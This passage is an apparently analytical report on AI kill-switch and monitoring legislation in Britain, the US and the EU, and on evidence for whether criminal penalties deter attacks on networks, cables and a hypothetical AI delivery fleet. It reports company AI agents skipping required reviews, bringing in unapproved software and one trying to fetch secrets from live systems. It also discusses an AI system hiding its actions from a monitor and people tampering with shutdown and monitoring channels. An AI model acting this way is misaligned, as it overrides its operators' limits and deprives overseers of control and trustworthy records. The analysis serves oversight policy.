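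The two concerns are more compatible than they seem. Every remote shutdown link lets its legitimate user stop a machine, but also gives attackers a target worth taking over. Whether a legal duty to build such links improves security depends on how well the same law protects them, and NC12 at least included an initial requirement to protect them.

### The argument over shutdown powers

In early September 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea in the House of Lords, proposing an amendment to the same bill that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned. He called it "a necessary emergency kill switch" and argued that the government had no clear statutory power to order an emergency shutdown, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026).

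The government rejected the idea on 11 September. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government added that companies are responsible for developing their products safely. Officials were still considering narrower measures for the most serious risks.

Supporters had already answered much of this objection before the government raised it. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, argued that NC12 would help if someone used British data centres to launch cyber attacks, or if a company was developing dangerous AI in Britain. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* quotes him as saying that Britain is not "truly sovereign on AI" if it cannot shut systems down in such cases.

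Each side is right about a different case. A British order could not stop a model running in Virginia, and if the developer keeps a copy there, shutting down the British one might achieve little. But if an attack depends on computers in Slough, the fact that other computers exist abroad is a weak argument against being able to shut down the ones in Slough. The government's reply deals mainly with access to models, whereas NC12 also covered the data centres that run them.

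British dependence on foreign suppliers makes the foreign case more common. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) sums up one industry response, that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. In the June debate, Onwurah mentioned a recent American decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. For many British users, the switch for the AI they use is therefore already in another country and under another government's control.

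Another objection is that a total shutdown is too blunt. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that a large organisation runs thousands of connected models and services, so stopping them all to deal with one agent could cause more damage than the incident. The executive would rather companies knew which passwords and network paths each agent can use and could revoke them individually. This is good advice for most incidents but a weaker argument against a power reserved for catastrophes. The American bill also already allows a company or the department to begin with a single account or capability.

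American critics predict instead that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing to exceed it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill could create "a sort of false baseline of safety". He also thought it "very unlikely" that the government could immediately use such a law to solve cyber intrusions. That doubt is persuasive for fast attacks, since the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred and consult two other officials. The prediction about companies is speculation, though the 30-day repair period shows how a company could meet the legal standard with a link that does not work.

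### What remained in the British bill

The government did take steps in October, but towards gathering information. On 12 October it said it would explore strengthening the bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI-related risks, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). It would also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. A week later it proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that detailed rules would follow after consultation with industry.

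How far the government's new powers would reach is debatable. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a commentary for the website UnHerd, describes a clause that would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If that reading is correct, the government has sought some power over the foreign developers that it said a kill switch could not stop. But a power to inspect foreign companies is hard to enforce without the help of their own governments.

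By late November the Lords had added a clause on AI agents, and MPs were debating the amended bill. The clause lets the government collect information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. In *Cyber security*, an opinion article for LBC, Miller objects that "you can't lose oversight you never had". He reports that when Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

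Miller wants businesses to check their AI agents continuously, and his company, HelmGuard, would benefit from stricter rules, but its experience is still a useful example. HelmGuard found that its own agents had skipped required reviews and brought in unapproved software, and that one had tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems. Its defences stopped that attempt, so no incident occurred. Miller writes that under the bill, companies would report such a near miss voluntarily, if at all. The British clause, like the American bill, depends on monitoring that it does not require.

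Some peers wanted to go further. According to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*, Lord Tarassenko proposed giving the government's AI Security Institute statutory powers, and Lord Birt proposed a single regulator for cyber resilience, which the government resisted. An earlier amendment in the Commons would have required technical information about AI-related incidents to be sent to the institute within 72 hours. That would have helped investigators compare cases, but only those someone had already noticed.

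### Duties in Europe and the American states

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically in logs. Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems, including a way to interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 15 requires cybersecurity, including resilience against outsiders who try to alter how the systems work. Together these articles cover the monitoring channel, the control channel and part of their protection, but they leave much of the engineering to technical standards.

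Companies do not yet have to comply with the high-risk duties, because a law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 55 has applied since August 2025. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model and its infrastructure against cyber attack, and report serious incidents promptly. TechRadar correctly notes that Article 55 contains no "red button", but Article 14 of the Act does.

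Like the federal bill, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties on AI developers, mainly to report incidents. Both define incidents broadly enough to include a model evading its developer's monitoring, so a developer may have to report the evasion before it causes physical damage. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Congress may limit the rules that states can add. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in incident reporting, outside audits and risk transparency. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, published a summary of a version that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that the text of this version had not yet appeared.

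### Hiding information from a regulator

The nearest thing to an AI-specific offence of tampering with monitoring is in a draft bill by the campaign group ControlAI. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban developing AI systems in Britain that are capable of neutralising or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Section 19 would make it a crime to give false or misleading information under sections 12 and 13, or to destroy, alter or conceal information that those sections require. The offender must intend to conceal information relevant to the law's enforcement. The maximum sentence would be two years in prison, a fine, or both.

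The scope of section 19 depends on sections 12 and 13. Section 12 would require suppliers of computing power to record who their customers are, how much capacity each one uses and, as far as they know, for what purpose. Section 13 covers precautions that developers must take while training AI systems. A cloud company that deleted a customer from its register to hide a dangerous project would commit the offence, but a manager who deleted vehicle 412's speed records would not, unless regulations under section 13 somehow required those records. ControlAI is concerned with the state's monitoring of the industry rather than the live channel between an AI system and its operator.

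Within that scope, the draft imposes a civil penalty under section 21 on a supplier that fails to keep its register without a reasonable excuse, and makes it a crime to falsify the register to mislead the government. This distinction between neglect and concealment would also suit AI monitoring logs, since logs are lost through carelessness far more easily than through malice.

The prison sentences are less well matched. Developing a banned system carries up to life imprisonment, so someone already doing that has little reason to fear another two years for hiding it. The two-year term would be more likely to deter a supplier's employee who is not otherwise involved but is asked by a customer to change a record. Section 20 of the draft also needs correcting. It sets the fine for an offence under section 13(7), which deals with reviewing a government assessment, but the offence is in section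 13(9).

The table shows how the American bill, the British amendment and the ControlAI draft would apply to four events, assuming that each measure covers the company involved.

| Event | H.R. 9917 | NC12 | ControlAI's section 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company lets its shutdown link fail | Civil penalty, unless it corrects a technical defect within 30 days | Offence, if regulations required the link | Not covered |
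| A manager turns off a monitoring tool | Not covered | Offence only if regulations required the tool | Offence only if he means to hide information that the draft requires |
| An outsider blocks a shutdown command | The company must report it; no penalty for the outsider | No offence for the outsider | Not covered |
| An AI system hides its actions from a monitor | The company must report it; the department may order a shutdown | Ministers may order a shutdown if a catastrophic emergency results | Not covered, unless a person also conceals required information |

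Existing criminal law already covers most attacks by outsiders, which may be why legislators have concentrated on companies.

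## Do criminal penalties and police action reduce attacks on networks?

Criminal law protects the delivery fleet only if it changes what attackers do. Most of the evidence comes from studies of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic until it stops responding, and from the American telecommunications industry's counts of thefts from its lines. The most successful police operation cut denial-of-service attacks by about a third for ten weeks, though some attackers moved elsewhere. The evidence that longer sentences help is much weaker.

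### Probability and severity

Economists assume that people weigh the expected gain from a crime against the expected punishment, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. Suppose a man is thinking of jamming the fleet's radio link and demanding money to stop, and he regards a conviction, with its fine, prison term and lost earnings, as equivalent to losing $100,000. The expected punishment is $1,000 if his chance of conviction is 1%, and $10,000 if it is 10%. If he expects the company to pay him $5,000, he goes ahead when the chance is 1% but not when it is 10%.

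Legislators could also reach $10,000 by leaving the chance at 1% and raising the penalty to the equivalent of $1 million. Both reforms produce the same expected penalty, but offenders do not seem to respond to them equally. Criminologists, notably Daniel Nagin, have concluded that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. *Booting the Booters* (2019), by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, likewise refers to a long history of research suggesting that harsh sentences deter little. One plausible reason is that offenders who do not expect to be caught have no reason to care whether the sentence is two years or ten.

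This finding has limits. Deterrence depends on how likely the offender thinks punishment is, which may be very different from the real likelihood. Even certain punishment must be severe enough to matter, since a guaranteed $50 fine would not stop anyone from extorting $5,000. Much of the research also concerns offences such as burglary and assault. Png, Wang and Wang (2008) point out in *The Deterrent and Displacement Effects of Information Security Enforcement* that these are far removed from attacks on computers. They also expected computer attackers to be fairly young, and therefore to react to enforcement mainly in the short term.

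Making conviction more likely also costs more than lengthening sentences, because it takes investigators, laboratories and help from other countries, while a parliament can double a sentence with one vote.

### Enforcement across borders

The Budapest Convention offers a rough test of whether more certain punishment deters attacks, because it makes it easier for police in one country to obtain evidence and suspects from another but does not set sentence lengths. In *Cybercrime deterrence and international legislation*, Hui, Kim and Wang (2017) examined denial-of-service attacks recorded in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. They estimate that enforcing the convention reduced attacks by at least 11.8%. Countries that enforced it but made a reservation about international cooperation did not see a similar reduction. This suggests that cooperation accounted for much of the effect,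 although governments that avoid cooperating may also differ in other ways.

The 11.8% is an average effect of having the convention in force, so it does not show whether the effect grew or faded. Hui and colleagues also found that some attacks moved elsewhere, so the figure is not a worldwide reduction. HKUST (2017), the Hong Kong university that publicised the study, says they moved to countries that had not signed. Part of the benefit to a delivery company in a country that joined would therefore have come from attacks shifting to companies in countries that did not.

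Png and colleagues collected 192 news reports of police and court action against computer attackers, from investigations to prison sentences, in 15 countries between January 2004 and June 2006. They compared the number of attacks coming from a country in the week before and after each report with the number at other times. A country's own enforcement had no measurable effect on the attacks coming from it. The estimate was a fall of 1.4% with a standard error of 4.75 percentage points, so the true change could easily have been zero or an increase.

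American enforcement had a clearer but unwelcome effect. Attacks from the other 14 countries were 14% higher around the time of each American report. Png and colleagues think attackers responded by moving their operations to hijacked computers in countries with weaker enforcement. The data show only the country of the machine that sent the attack, so attackers in Ohio could have switched to machines in Brazil and kept attacking the same victims. In that case, enforcement would have rerouted the attacks without protecting anyone.

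There are reasons to be cautious about the 14%. It fell to 7% when the researchers counted only the week after each report, a drop they attribute to leaks or slow reporting. Each American report also counts for every other country on the same days, so a computer worm that spread worldwide in that fortnight would look like displacement. The study also cannot show what happened after the fortnight. A second method, which predicted how many attacks there would have been without enforcement, gave more encouraging results. Reports of enforcement coincided with an average of 12% fewer attacks in the United States, Britain, Italy and Sweden, though the effect in the other five countries was unclear.

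The study also offers a weak test of whether harsher penalties deter more attacks. In its estimates for domestic enforcement, attacks fell by 7.3% around reports of prison sentences and by 6.4% around reports of fines, and neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. These results hardly support Png and colleagues' claim that prison deterred attacks much more than fines did.

### Raids on attack-for-hire websites

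Later researchers had a better opportunity to study police action because people could by then buy denial-of-service attacks. A "booter" is a website that floods a target with traffic on a customer's behalf, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. A common method is to send small requests to badly configured servers, known as reflectors, with the victim's address forged as the sender's. The servers then send much larger replies to the victim.

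Collier and colleagues counted these attacks with decoy servers that posed as reflectors, and checked the results against the running totals that booters publish to attract customers. They modelled attacks from June 2016 to April 2019. They compared each week's attacks with the number expected from the long-term trend and the season, because for most events there was no unaffected group of countries to use as a comparison. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, used a similar method on four datasets from July 2021 to June 2023.

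| Event | Date | Change in attacks | Duration | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hacking site HackForums closes its booter section | October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| A British court sentences a man over the booter vDOS | December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Police shut down the booter Webstresser | April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks, after a two-week delay | Collier and colleagues |
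| A US court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software | October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests | December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| The FBI seizes 49 web addresses | December 2022 | −20% to −40% | At most about 6 weeks | Vu and colleagues |
| Police seize 13 more | May 2023 | No significant change | None | Vu and colleagues |

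Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases had no consistent effect, although the largest fall in the table followed one. That fall, in October 2018, ranged from 47% in attacks on Poland to an insignificant change in France, and other events may have disrupted the market at the same time. Longer sentences did not produce larger falls, though three cases are too few to settle the matter. In April 2017 a British court gave the operator of a booter called Titaniumstresser 24 months in custody, and the model shows no significant drop. The man sentenced over vDOS received a suspended sentence, and the Mirai author received six months' home confinement, community service and a large restitution order.

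The action that took the least effort had the longest effect. HackForums' owner closed the site's booter section after a phone call with an FBI agent, while the site was attracting bad publicity. Customers lost the place where they found and compared booters. This differs from deterrence by punishment, because a teenager who cannot find a booter may be no more afraid of the police than before.

The table probably makes the effects look more certain than they are. Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell well below the predicted number, then matched those periods to events. Some matches could be coincidences because there were so many arrests and court cases to choose from. The researchers acknowledge that unknown factors may have caused the drops. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely in some cases. For example, attacks on the United States and several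 European countries fell significantly after police shut down Webstresser, but attacks on Russia did not, which the researchers relate to Russia's approach to extradition.

*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found a smaller benefit from the December 2018 raid, using traffic records from a major internet exchange and two network providers. Traffic sent to reflectors fell immediately, but the traffic reaching victims and the number of attacks did not change significantly. Collier and colleagues suggest that the study missed part of the effect because it covered only a few months and so could not adjust for seasonal variation. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because decoy reflectors measure the traffic sent to reflectors, which fell in both studies. The evidence is less encouraging for the traffic that reaches victims, which is what matters to a company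 under attack. The booters' own totals also fell, which supports the larger estimate.

### Where the customers went

Before the December 2018 raid, three large booters and many small ones shared the market. The raid closed two of the large ones. The market eventually recovered, and the third large booter ended up with about 60% of it. Some smaller booters also gained customers, although a sudden influx could overwhelm them. In March 2019 one of the closed booters returned under a similar name, and the number of attacks that booters reported began to grow again. Collier and colleagues believe that some of this growth came from attackers who switched from using reflectors to sending traffic directly from networks of hijacked computers.

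Police action can also provoke attacks. After Dutch police led the Webstresser operation, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks. The researchers think these were reprisals against the police.

The raids that began in December 2022 were larger, but the recovery was faster. Of the 48 booters that lost their web addresses in the first wave, 25 came back, half of those within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second wave came back. The revived websites received 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, yet the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters took the business or that customers switched to other methods. Many customers could easily find another seller, since about a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized websites visited more than one.

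Even the six-week estimate may be too high. Attacks also fell around Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable raid, and the fall was statistically significant in two of the four datasets. Part of the decrease in December 2022 may therefore have been seasonal.

Vu and colleagues think that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators, while others buy a new web address and carry on. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the research, argues that it would be a success if booters became niche services for committed criminals instead of casual tools for teenagers. That is a reasonable aim for reducing the total number of attacks, but it would help the delivery fleet less, because someone who wants to hold 1,000 vehicles to ransom is more likely to be a committed criminal.

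### Telling people that it is illegal

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that appeared when young people in Britain searched for booters. The advertisements warned that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The campaign had a better comparison group than the raids, because the United States shares Britain's language and much of its booter culture but did not receive the advertisements. Attacks on both countries had grown during 2017. During the campaign, they kept growing in the United States but stayed almost flat in Britain. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the campaign ended.

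Vu and colleagues report that the campaign cost a few thousand pounds and that similar advertisements in other European countries had mixed, short-lived effects. The campaign did not change the penalty and probably had little effect on the real chance of conviction. Collier and colleagues think it worked by correcting many newcomers' belief that booting was harmless and effectively legal, rather than by making people calculate their risks.

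Many users took few precautions. When Vu and colleagues recorded visits to the seized websites, only about 2% of sessions came through a service that hides the visitor's IP address, so few visitors are likely to have thought that the police were looking for them. But an extortionist who forges stop commands already knows that he is breaking the law, so he would learn nothing new from an advertisement.

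### Stolen copper and cut fibre

People who cut telecommunications lines also face criminal penalties, and several American states have recently raised them. NCTA's *Protecting the Nation’s Critical Communications Infrastructure from Theft & Vandalism* (2025), a report from the cable industry's trade association, counts incidents up to June 2025. NCTA (2026) reports 18,327 incidents for all of 2025, affecting 11.8 million customers. If the two counts are comparable, subtracting the incidents in the first half of the year from this total gives the number in the second half.

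| Period | Incidents | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| June to December 2024 | 5,770 | 824 |
| January to June 2025 | 9,770 | 1,628 |
| July to December 2025 | 8,557 (by subtraction) | 1,426 |

The size of the increase depends on how many months the first count covers. In June 2026 NCTA reported a 59% rise since 2024, which matches the numbers if the 5,770 incidents took place over six months. But June to December is seven months, which makes the rise 85%. A speech published by the FCC gives the period for the same 5,770 incidents as May to December, which is eight months and would make the rise 112%.

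Neither the rise in incidents since 2024 nor the fall in the second half of 2025 shows whether tougher penalties deter attacks. Kentucky, Texas and Minnesota were among the states that had strengthened their laws by October 2025, but national totals do not show what happened in those states before and after. Another 13 states passed laws in the first months of 2026, after every incident in the table. Four of them, Colorado, Connecticut, Oregon and Virginia, adopted felony-level protections. The federal bill that would extend protection to private lines has not passed, so it cannot have deterred anyone yet.

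The count has other weaknesses as a test of penalties. It includes only participating companies, and each records incidents in its own way. If more companies join, or if an industry campaign prompts staff to report incidents more carefully, the total rises without any extra crime. NCTA says the true number is unknown and probably higher, and Wireless Estimator's *Communications infrastructure theft and vandalism are more severe than presented* makes a similar argument. NCTA also wants tougher laws, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem, though this does not make its figures wrong.

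The most obvious rival explanation is the price of copper, which rose from about $2.80 a pound in 2020 to $4.55 in October 2024. If the gain from a theft rises by more than the expected punishment, thefts can increase even though the new penalty deters some that would otherwise have happened.

Timing also makes the law's effect hard to measure. Companies in Oregon and Washington reported that incidents doubled between 2024 and 2025, and Oregon adopted its felony-level protections the following year. Legislators tend to act after a bad year, and incidents often fall after a bad year even without a new law. A sound test would follow the same companies in Oregon and in a similar state that kept its old law, before and after the change. Copper prices would affect both states, so they would be less likely to distort the comparison. The test would also need arrest and conviction counts, because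 a felony law adds little to the expected punishment if the police rarely investigate.

### From these cases to AI links

Some of this evidence applies directly to the delivery fleet. A booter could flood the company's server just as it floods a game player's connection, and a copper thief could cut the company's cable. Booters are a limited threat to well-defended servers, but Kopp and colleagues bought a premium attack that peaked at about 20 gigabits per second, enough to take down an ordinary web service. Raids on booters could therefore spare the fleet some attacks for a few weeks. A special penalty for attacking AI links would not deter the thief, who doesn't know that the cable carries stop commands, so any deterrence would have to come from the penalty for cutting any cable.

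There is no comparable public market for forged stop commands, so police have no popular website to seize. To punish forged commands or false reports, they have to find the individual attacker. Suppose the company recognises half of all attacks as attacks, the police identify the attacker in a fifth of those cases, and courts convict half of the people identified. The chance of conviction is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%. With a penalty worth $100,000, the expected punishment is $5,000.

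An attacker who also tampers with the monitoring channel can reduce his expected punishment. If false reports make the stoppage look like a software fault, the company might recognise only one attack in ten. The chance of conviction would then fall to 1% and the expected punishment to $1,000, even with the same laws and policing. Better monitoring raises the expected punishment, so a company that invests in it strengthens the threat of punishment as well as its own defences.

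For an attacker abroad, the last step is more likely to fail. Police may know his name and still be unable to arrest him, especially if a government protects him. The results on the Budapest Convention suggest that cooperation between countries can help, but they date from 2004 to 2008 and concern flooding attacks, which are much cruder than a forged command.

The possible profit may also be much larger. A booter customer who wants to win a game has little to gain, which may be why a warning or a missing website can put him off. If someone expects to extort $500,000 from the delivery company and has a 5% chance of being convicted, the penalty would have to be worth $10 million for the expected punishment to match his gain. No court could make most offenders pay that much, and few people would weigh a prison term so precisely. Raising the chance of conviction would help, but even at 50% the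 penalty would have to be worth $1 million.

If a government raised the penalty for attacking AI links, it would struggle to tell whether the change had worked. Researchers could detect a one-third fall in booter attacks because they were counting tens of thousands every week. If a fleet suffers three attacks one year and two the next, that is also a one-third fall, but it could easily be due to chance.

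## Can the law deter governments, insiders or the AI system itself?

Punishment deters people who expect the police to catch them and who have something to lose. Three possible attackers on the delivery fleet fit that description poorly. A government can usually keep its agents out of foreign courts, so it has little reason to expect punishment. An insider is easy to find, but her permission to use the system makes some charges hard to prove. An AI system has no money or liberty to lose and no court can try it, so the law can act only on the people and companies behind it.

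### Governments

Suppose a foreign intelligence service halts all 1,000 vehicles by sending forged commands through a hijacked server in a third country. Investigators have to trace the commands to the server, then to a person, then to the government that employs that person. The best evidence linking the person to the government may be an intercepted conversation that the investigators' own intelligence agencies refuse to reveal in court.

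Even with good evidence, a country generally cannot prosecute another state in its own courts. Prosecutors therefore charge individuals, but a prosecution requires jurisdiction over the act and, in practice, custody of the suspect. Some foreign officials also have personal immunity, and lawyers disagree about how far immunity covers an official who hacks on his government's orders.

Damage to sea cables is a useful test of how often prosecutors can meet these conditions. Such damage should be easier to prosecute than a forged command, because the ship involved is large, slow and normally broadcasts its position.

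### Three ships and eight cables

On Christmas Day 2024 the tanker Eagle S, registered in the Cook Islands, dragged its anchor for about 90 km and damaged five cables in the Gulf of Finland. The cables lay in Finland's exclusive economic zone, the waters beyond a country's territorial sea where it controls the resources but foreign ships may sail freely. Finnish prosecutors charged the captain and two officers and asked for at least two and a half years in prison for each, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), which cites the Finnish broadcaster Yle.

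The prosecutors alleged that the officers knew the anchor winch was in poor repair and neglected their duties, as the Helsinki District Court's *District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (2025) explains. They did not claim that the men had meant to cut anything. The court decided that neglect of duties on board made the event an "incident of navigation", which only the ship's flag state or the defendants' home countries can prosecute under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It therefore dismissed the case in October 2025.

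The Helsinki Court of Appeal overturned that decision on 27 August 2026. *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the court accepted that the anchor's first fall could have been an accident. But when the Finnish authorities then contacted the ship, the crew falsely replied that both anchors were raised and secured. The ship sailed on for more than three hours and severed four more cables, which the court did not regard as an accident. EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) adds that the court treated the offence as committed in Finland because its consequences occurred there.

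The ruling came too late to be of much use against these defendants, who had already left Finland. A prosecution is unlikely because they probably would not agree to return, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court*. The defendants and the shipping company have also asked Finland's Supreme Court for permission to appeal.

Damages are also hard to recover. The ship put Estlink 2, a power cable, out of service for about six months. The cable's owners are claiming roughly €105 million from the three officers, who are unlikely to have it. The owners could have seized the tanker, but Fingrid (2025), the Finnish co-owner, said taking it over and maintaining it would probably cost more than it was worth. The police operation alone cost about €1.39 million, according to ERR's *Eagle S-i hõivamise operatsioon läks Soomele maksma 1,4 miljonit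 eurot*.

Finland did better with the Fitburg, a cargo ship that damaged two telecommunications cables on 31 December 2025. This time the authorities kept the two defendants in the country with travel bans. On 5 November 2026 the Helsinki District Court sentenced the Russian captain to three years and six months in prison and an Azerbaijani crew member to two years and ten months, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable* (2026). The court also ordered them to jointly pay about €1.9 million. The captain plans to appeal.

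The court found that both men had acted intentionally. PortNews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain and Azerbaijani bosun for Baltic cable damage* reports that the anchor was up and its securing mechanism working when the ship left St Petersburg, and that it came down before the ship left Russian waters. The crew member helped keep the ship moving for about two hours after the Finnish authorities first made contact. Since the offences were intentional and had consequences in Finland, the court rejected the argument that it had no jurisdiction.

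In February 2025 the Hong Tai 58, a cargo ship registered in Togo with a Chinese crew, anchored about five nautical miles off the Taiwanese coast. This was well inside the usual 12-mile limit of territorial waters, so Taiwan did not have to argue about jurisdiction on the high seas. The anchor failed to hold, and the ship drifted in zigzags for more than two days before the coastguard arrived and ordered it to leave. Half an hour later the cable to the Penghu islands snapped, apparently as the crew raised the anchor. Because the coastguard was already there, it could stop the ship almost immediately.

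The captain, Wang Yuliang, said that he had been careless and had no reason to break a cable. The Tainan District Court convicted him of intentional damage in June 2025 without finding that he wanted the cable to break, because Taiwanese law requires only that a person foresee the damage and accept it. The ship's electronic chart marked the cable with a red line, anchoring there was forbidden, and he let the anchor drag without taking any other precaution. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, where the law allowed one to seven. A higher court dismissed his appeal and the conviction is final, according to a March 2026 civil judgment that ordered him to pay the telephone company NT$18.2 million (about $570,000).

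| | Eagle S | Fitburg | Hong Tai 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Finland's exclusive economic zone | Gulf of Finland, outside territorial waters according to the defence | About five nautical miles off Taiwan |
| Cables damaged | Five | Two | One |
| State of mind | Prosecutors alleged neglect of duties | Court found intent | Court found that the captain foresaw and accepted the damage |
| Defendants | Left Finland | Under travel bans until the verdict | In prison |
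| Result | No trial on the merits; request to the Supreme Court pending in late October 2026 | Two prison sentences; captain plans to appeal | Three years in prison; final |

Custody and location explain much of the difference between these results. Taiwan had the captain in custody and clear jurisdiction. Finland now has a ruling that supports jurisdiction, but it does not have the officers of the Eagle S in custody. Such cases have rarely reached national courts, according to the criminal-law professor Kimmo Nuotio in Demokraatti's *Professori Fitburg-laivan käräjöinnistä* (2026).

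None of the three prosecutions held a government responsible, and it is uncertain whether any government was involved. Officials from several countries on the North and Baltic seas told Martin's publication that their governments were increasingly confident the cable breaks there were accidents. If they were, the prosecutions may still help by making captains check their anchors, but they provide little evidence of how a hostile state would react.

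The Taiwanese case is more suspicious. Wang said he took orders by satellite phone from an owner whose name he did not know. The ship had sailed up and down the Taiwan Strait for months without cargo, and he had disguised it as the Hong Tai 168 on the owner's instructions. The judges found the reason for the voyage questionable but never identified the owner. They could not confiscate the ship's communications equipment because it did not belong to Wang. Prosecutors dropped the case against the seven other crew members, and Taiwan deported them, according to The Maritime Executive's *Taiwan Orders Jailed Chinese Captain to Pay $560,000 for Damages to Cable* (2026).

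If a government did send the ship, it lost the captain of an old vessel for three years and can hire another. The next captain may ask for more money or refuse the job, so prison sentences could make deniable attacks harder to arrange even if they don't deter the government itself. There are too few cases to measure this effect. The Fitburg damaged cables three months after the Eagle S case was dismissed, which could easily be a coincidence, though the dismissal might have encouraged it.

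### Indictments and sanctions

State hackers rarely need to enter the country they attack, so prosecutors often charge them while they are abroad. In October 2020 the United States indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over Sandworm's attacks, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so the six will not face an American court as long as they stay there.

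Supporters of indictments argue that they penalize hackers even without an arrest, because an indicted hacker can never safely visit most of Europe. A talented student may consider this before joining an intelligence service. An indictment also makes detailed evidence public, which makes it harder for the accused government to deny the attack and easier for allies to respond together. Sanctions add a financial penalty, also without requiring an arrest, and can freeze a person's foreign assets and stop companies from dealing with his employer.

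The most encouraging example is the September 2015 agreement between the United States and China not to support hacking to steal business secrets for commercial gain. The United States had indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014 for stealing commercial secrets and threatened sanctions the following year. The charges may have helped, but the threat of sanctions shortly before a presidential visit probably put more pressure on China. The agreement also covered commercial theft, which a government might give up more readily than the ability to disrupt an enemy's transport in a war.

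Critics reply that most state hackers have no foreign assets to freeze and that their own government may reward them for being named. Publishing evidence can also show the attackers how investigators found them. Other governments can retaliate by indicting American or British officers, who might then be arrested when travelling abroad.

Sandworm's later conduct gives the critics weak support. Ukraine reported another attack by the group on its power grid in April 2022, eighteen months after the indictment. But Russia had invaded Ukraine by then, and a government willing to wage war is unlikely to be deterred by a US criminal charge.

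Indictments and sanctions are more likely to deter outsiders who help with a state operation than the state itself. A contractor who rents out servers, or a criminal who works part-time for an intelligence service, may want to travel, hold foreign bank accounts and keep other customers. This helps the delivery company only a little, since a government that badly wants to stop the fleet can use its own staff.

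### Insiders

An operator with a grievance is easier to identify than an outside attacker because she lives near the depot, is on the payroll and signs in under her own name. In the earlier calculation, an outside attacker had a 5% chance of conviction, partly because the police identified only one in five. If they can identify four out of five insiders, an insider's chance of conviction is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%.

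An operator's authorised access may, however, protect her from some computer-crime charges. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court decided that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. By the same reasoning, an operator who looks up vehicle positions for a gang of thieves might not be committing that offence, although she could be committing others.

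If such difficulties halved the conviction rate, her chance of conviction would be 10% (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25), still twice the outsider's. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible, because the hardest step in most computer-crime cases is finding out who did it.

Courts can also convict insiders of causing damage without deciding whether they were allowed to log in. Davis Lu, a software developer in the United States, planted code on his employer's network that locked out thousands of colleagues when the company disabled his account. The code's name contained his initials. According to the US Department of Justice, a judge sentenced him to four years in prison in August 2025. Lu was easy to identify and went ahead anyway, which illustrates the limits of deterring people who are angry or think they are cleverer than the investigators.

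An operator who can edit the logs could delete the record of her command, so identifying her depends on a monitoring channel she cannot change.

**Two-person approval** deters by denial, because it makes an insider attack less likely to succeed. An operator who wants to turn off the monitoring tool has to deceive or recruit a colleague, who may report her. The rule can fail if the second person approves requests without checking them, and it can cause harm if it delays an emergency stop. The delivery company could let any operator stop a single vehicle alone, but require two people to halt the whole fleet, disable monitoring or delete logs. It would then need two operators on duty at all hours in case of a fleet-wide emergency, which is expensive but probably worthwhile with 1,000 vehicles on the road.

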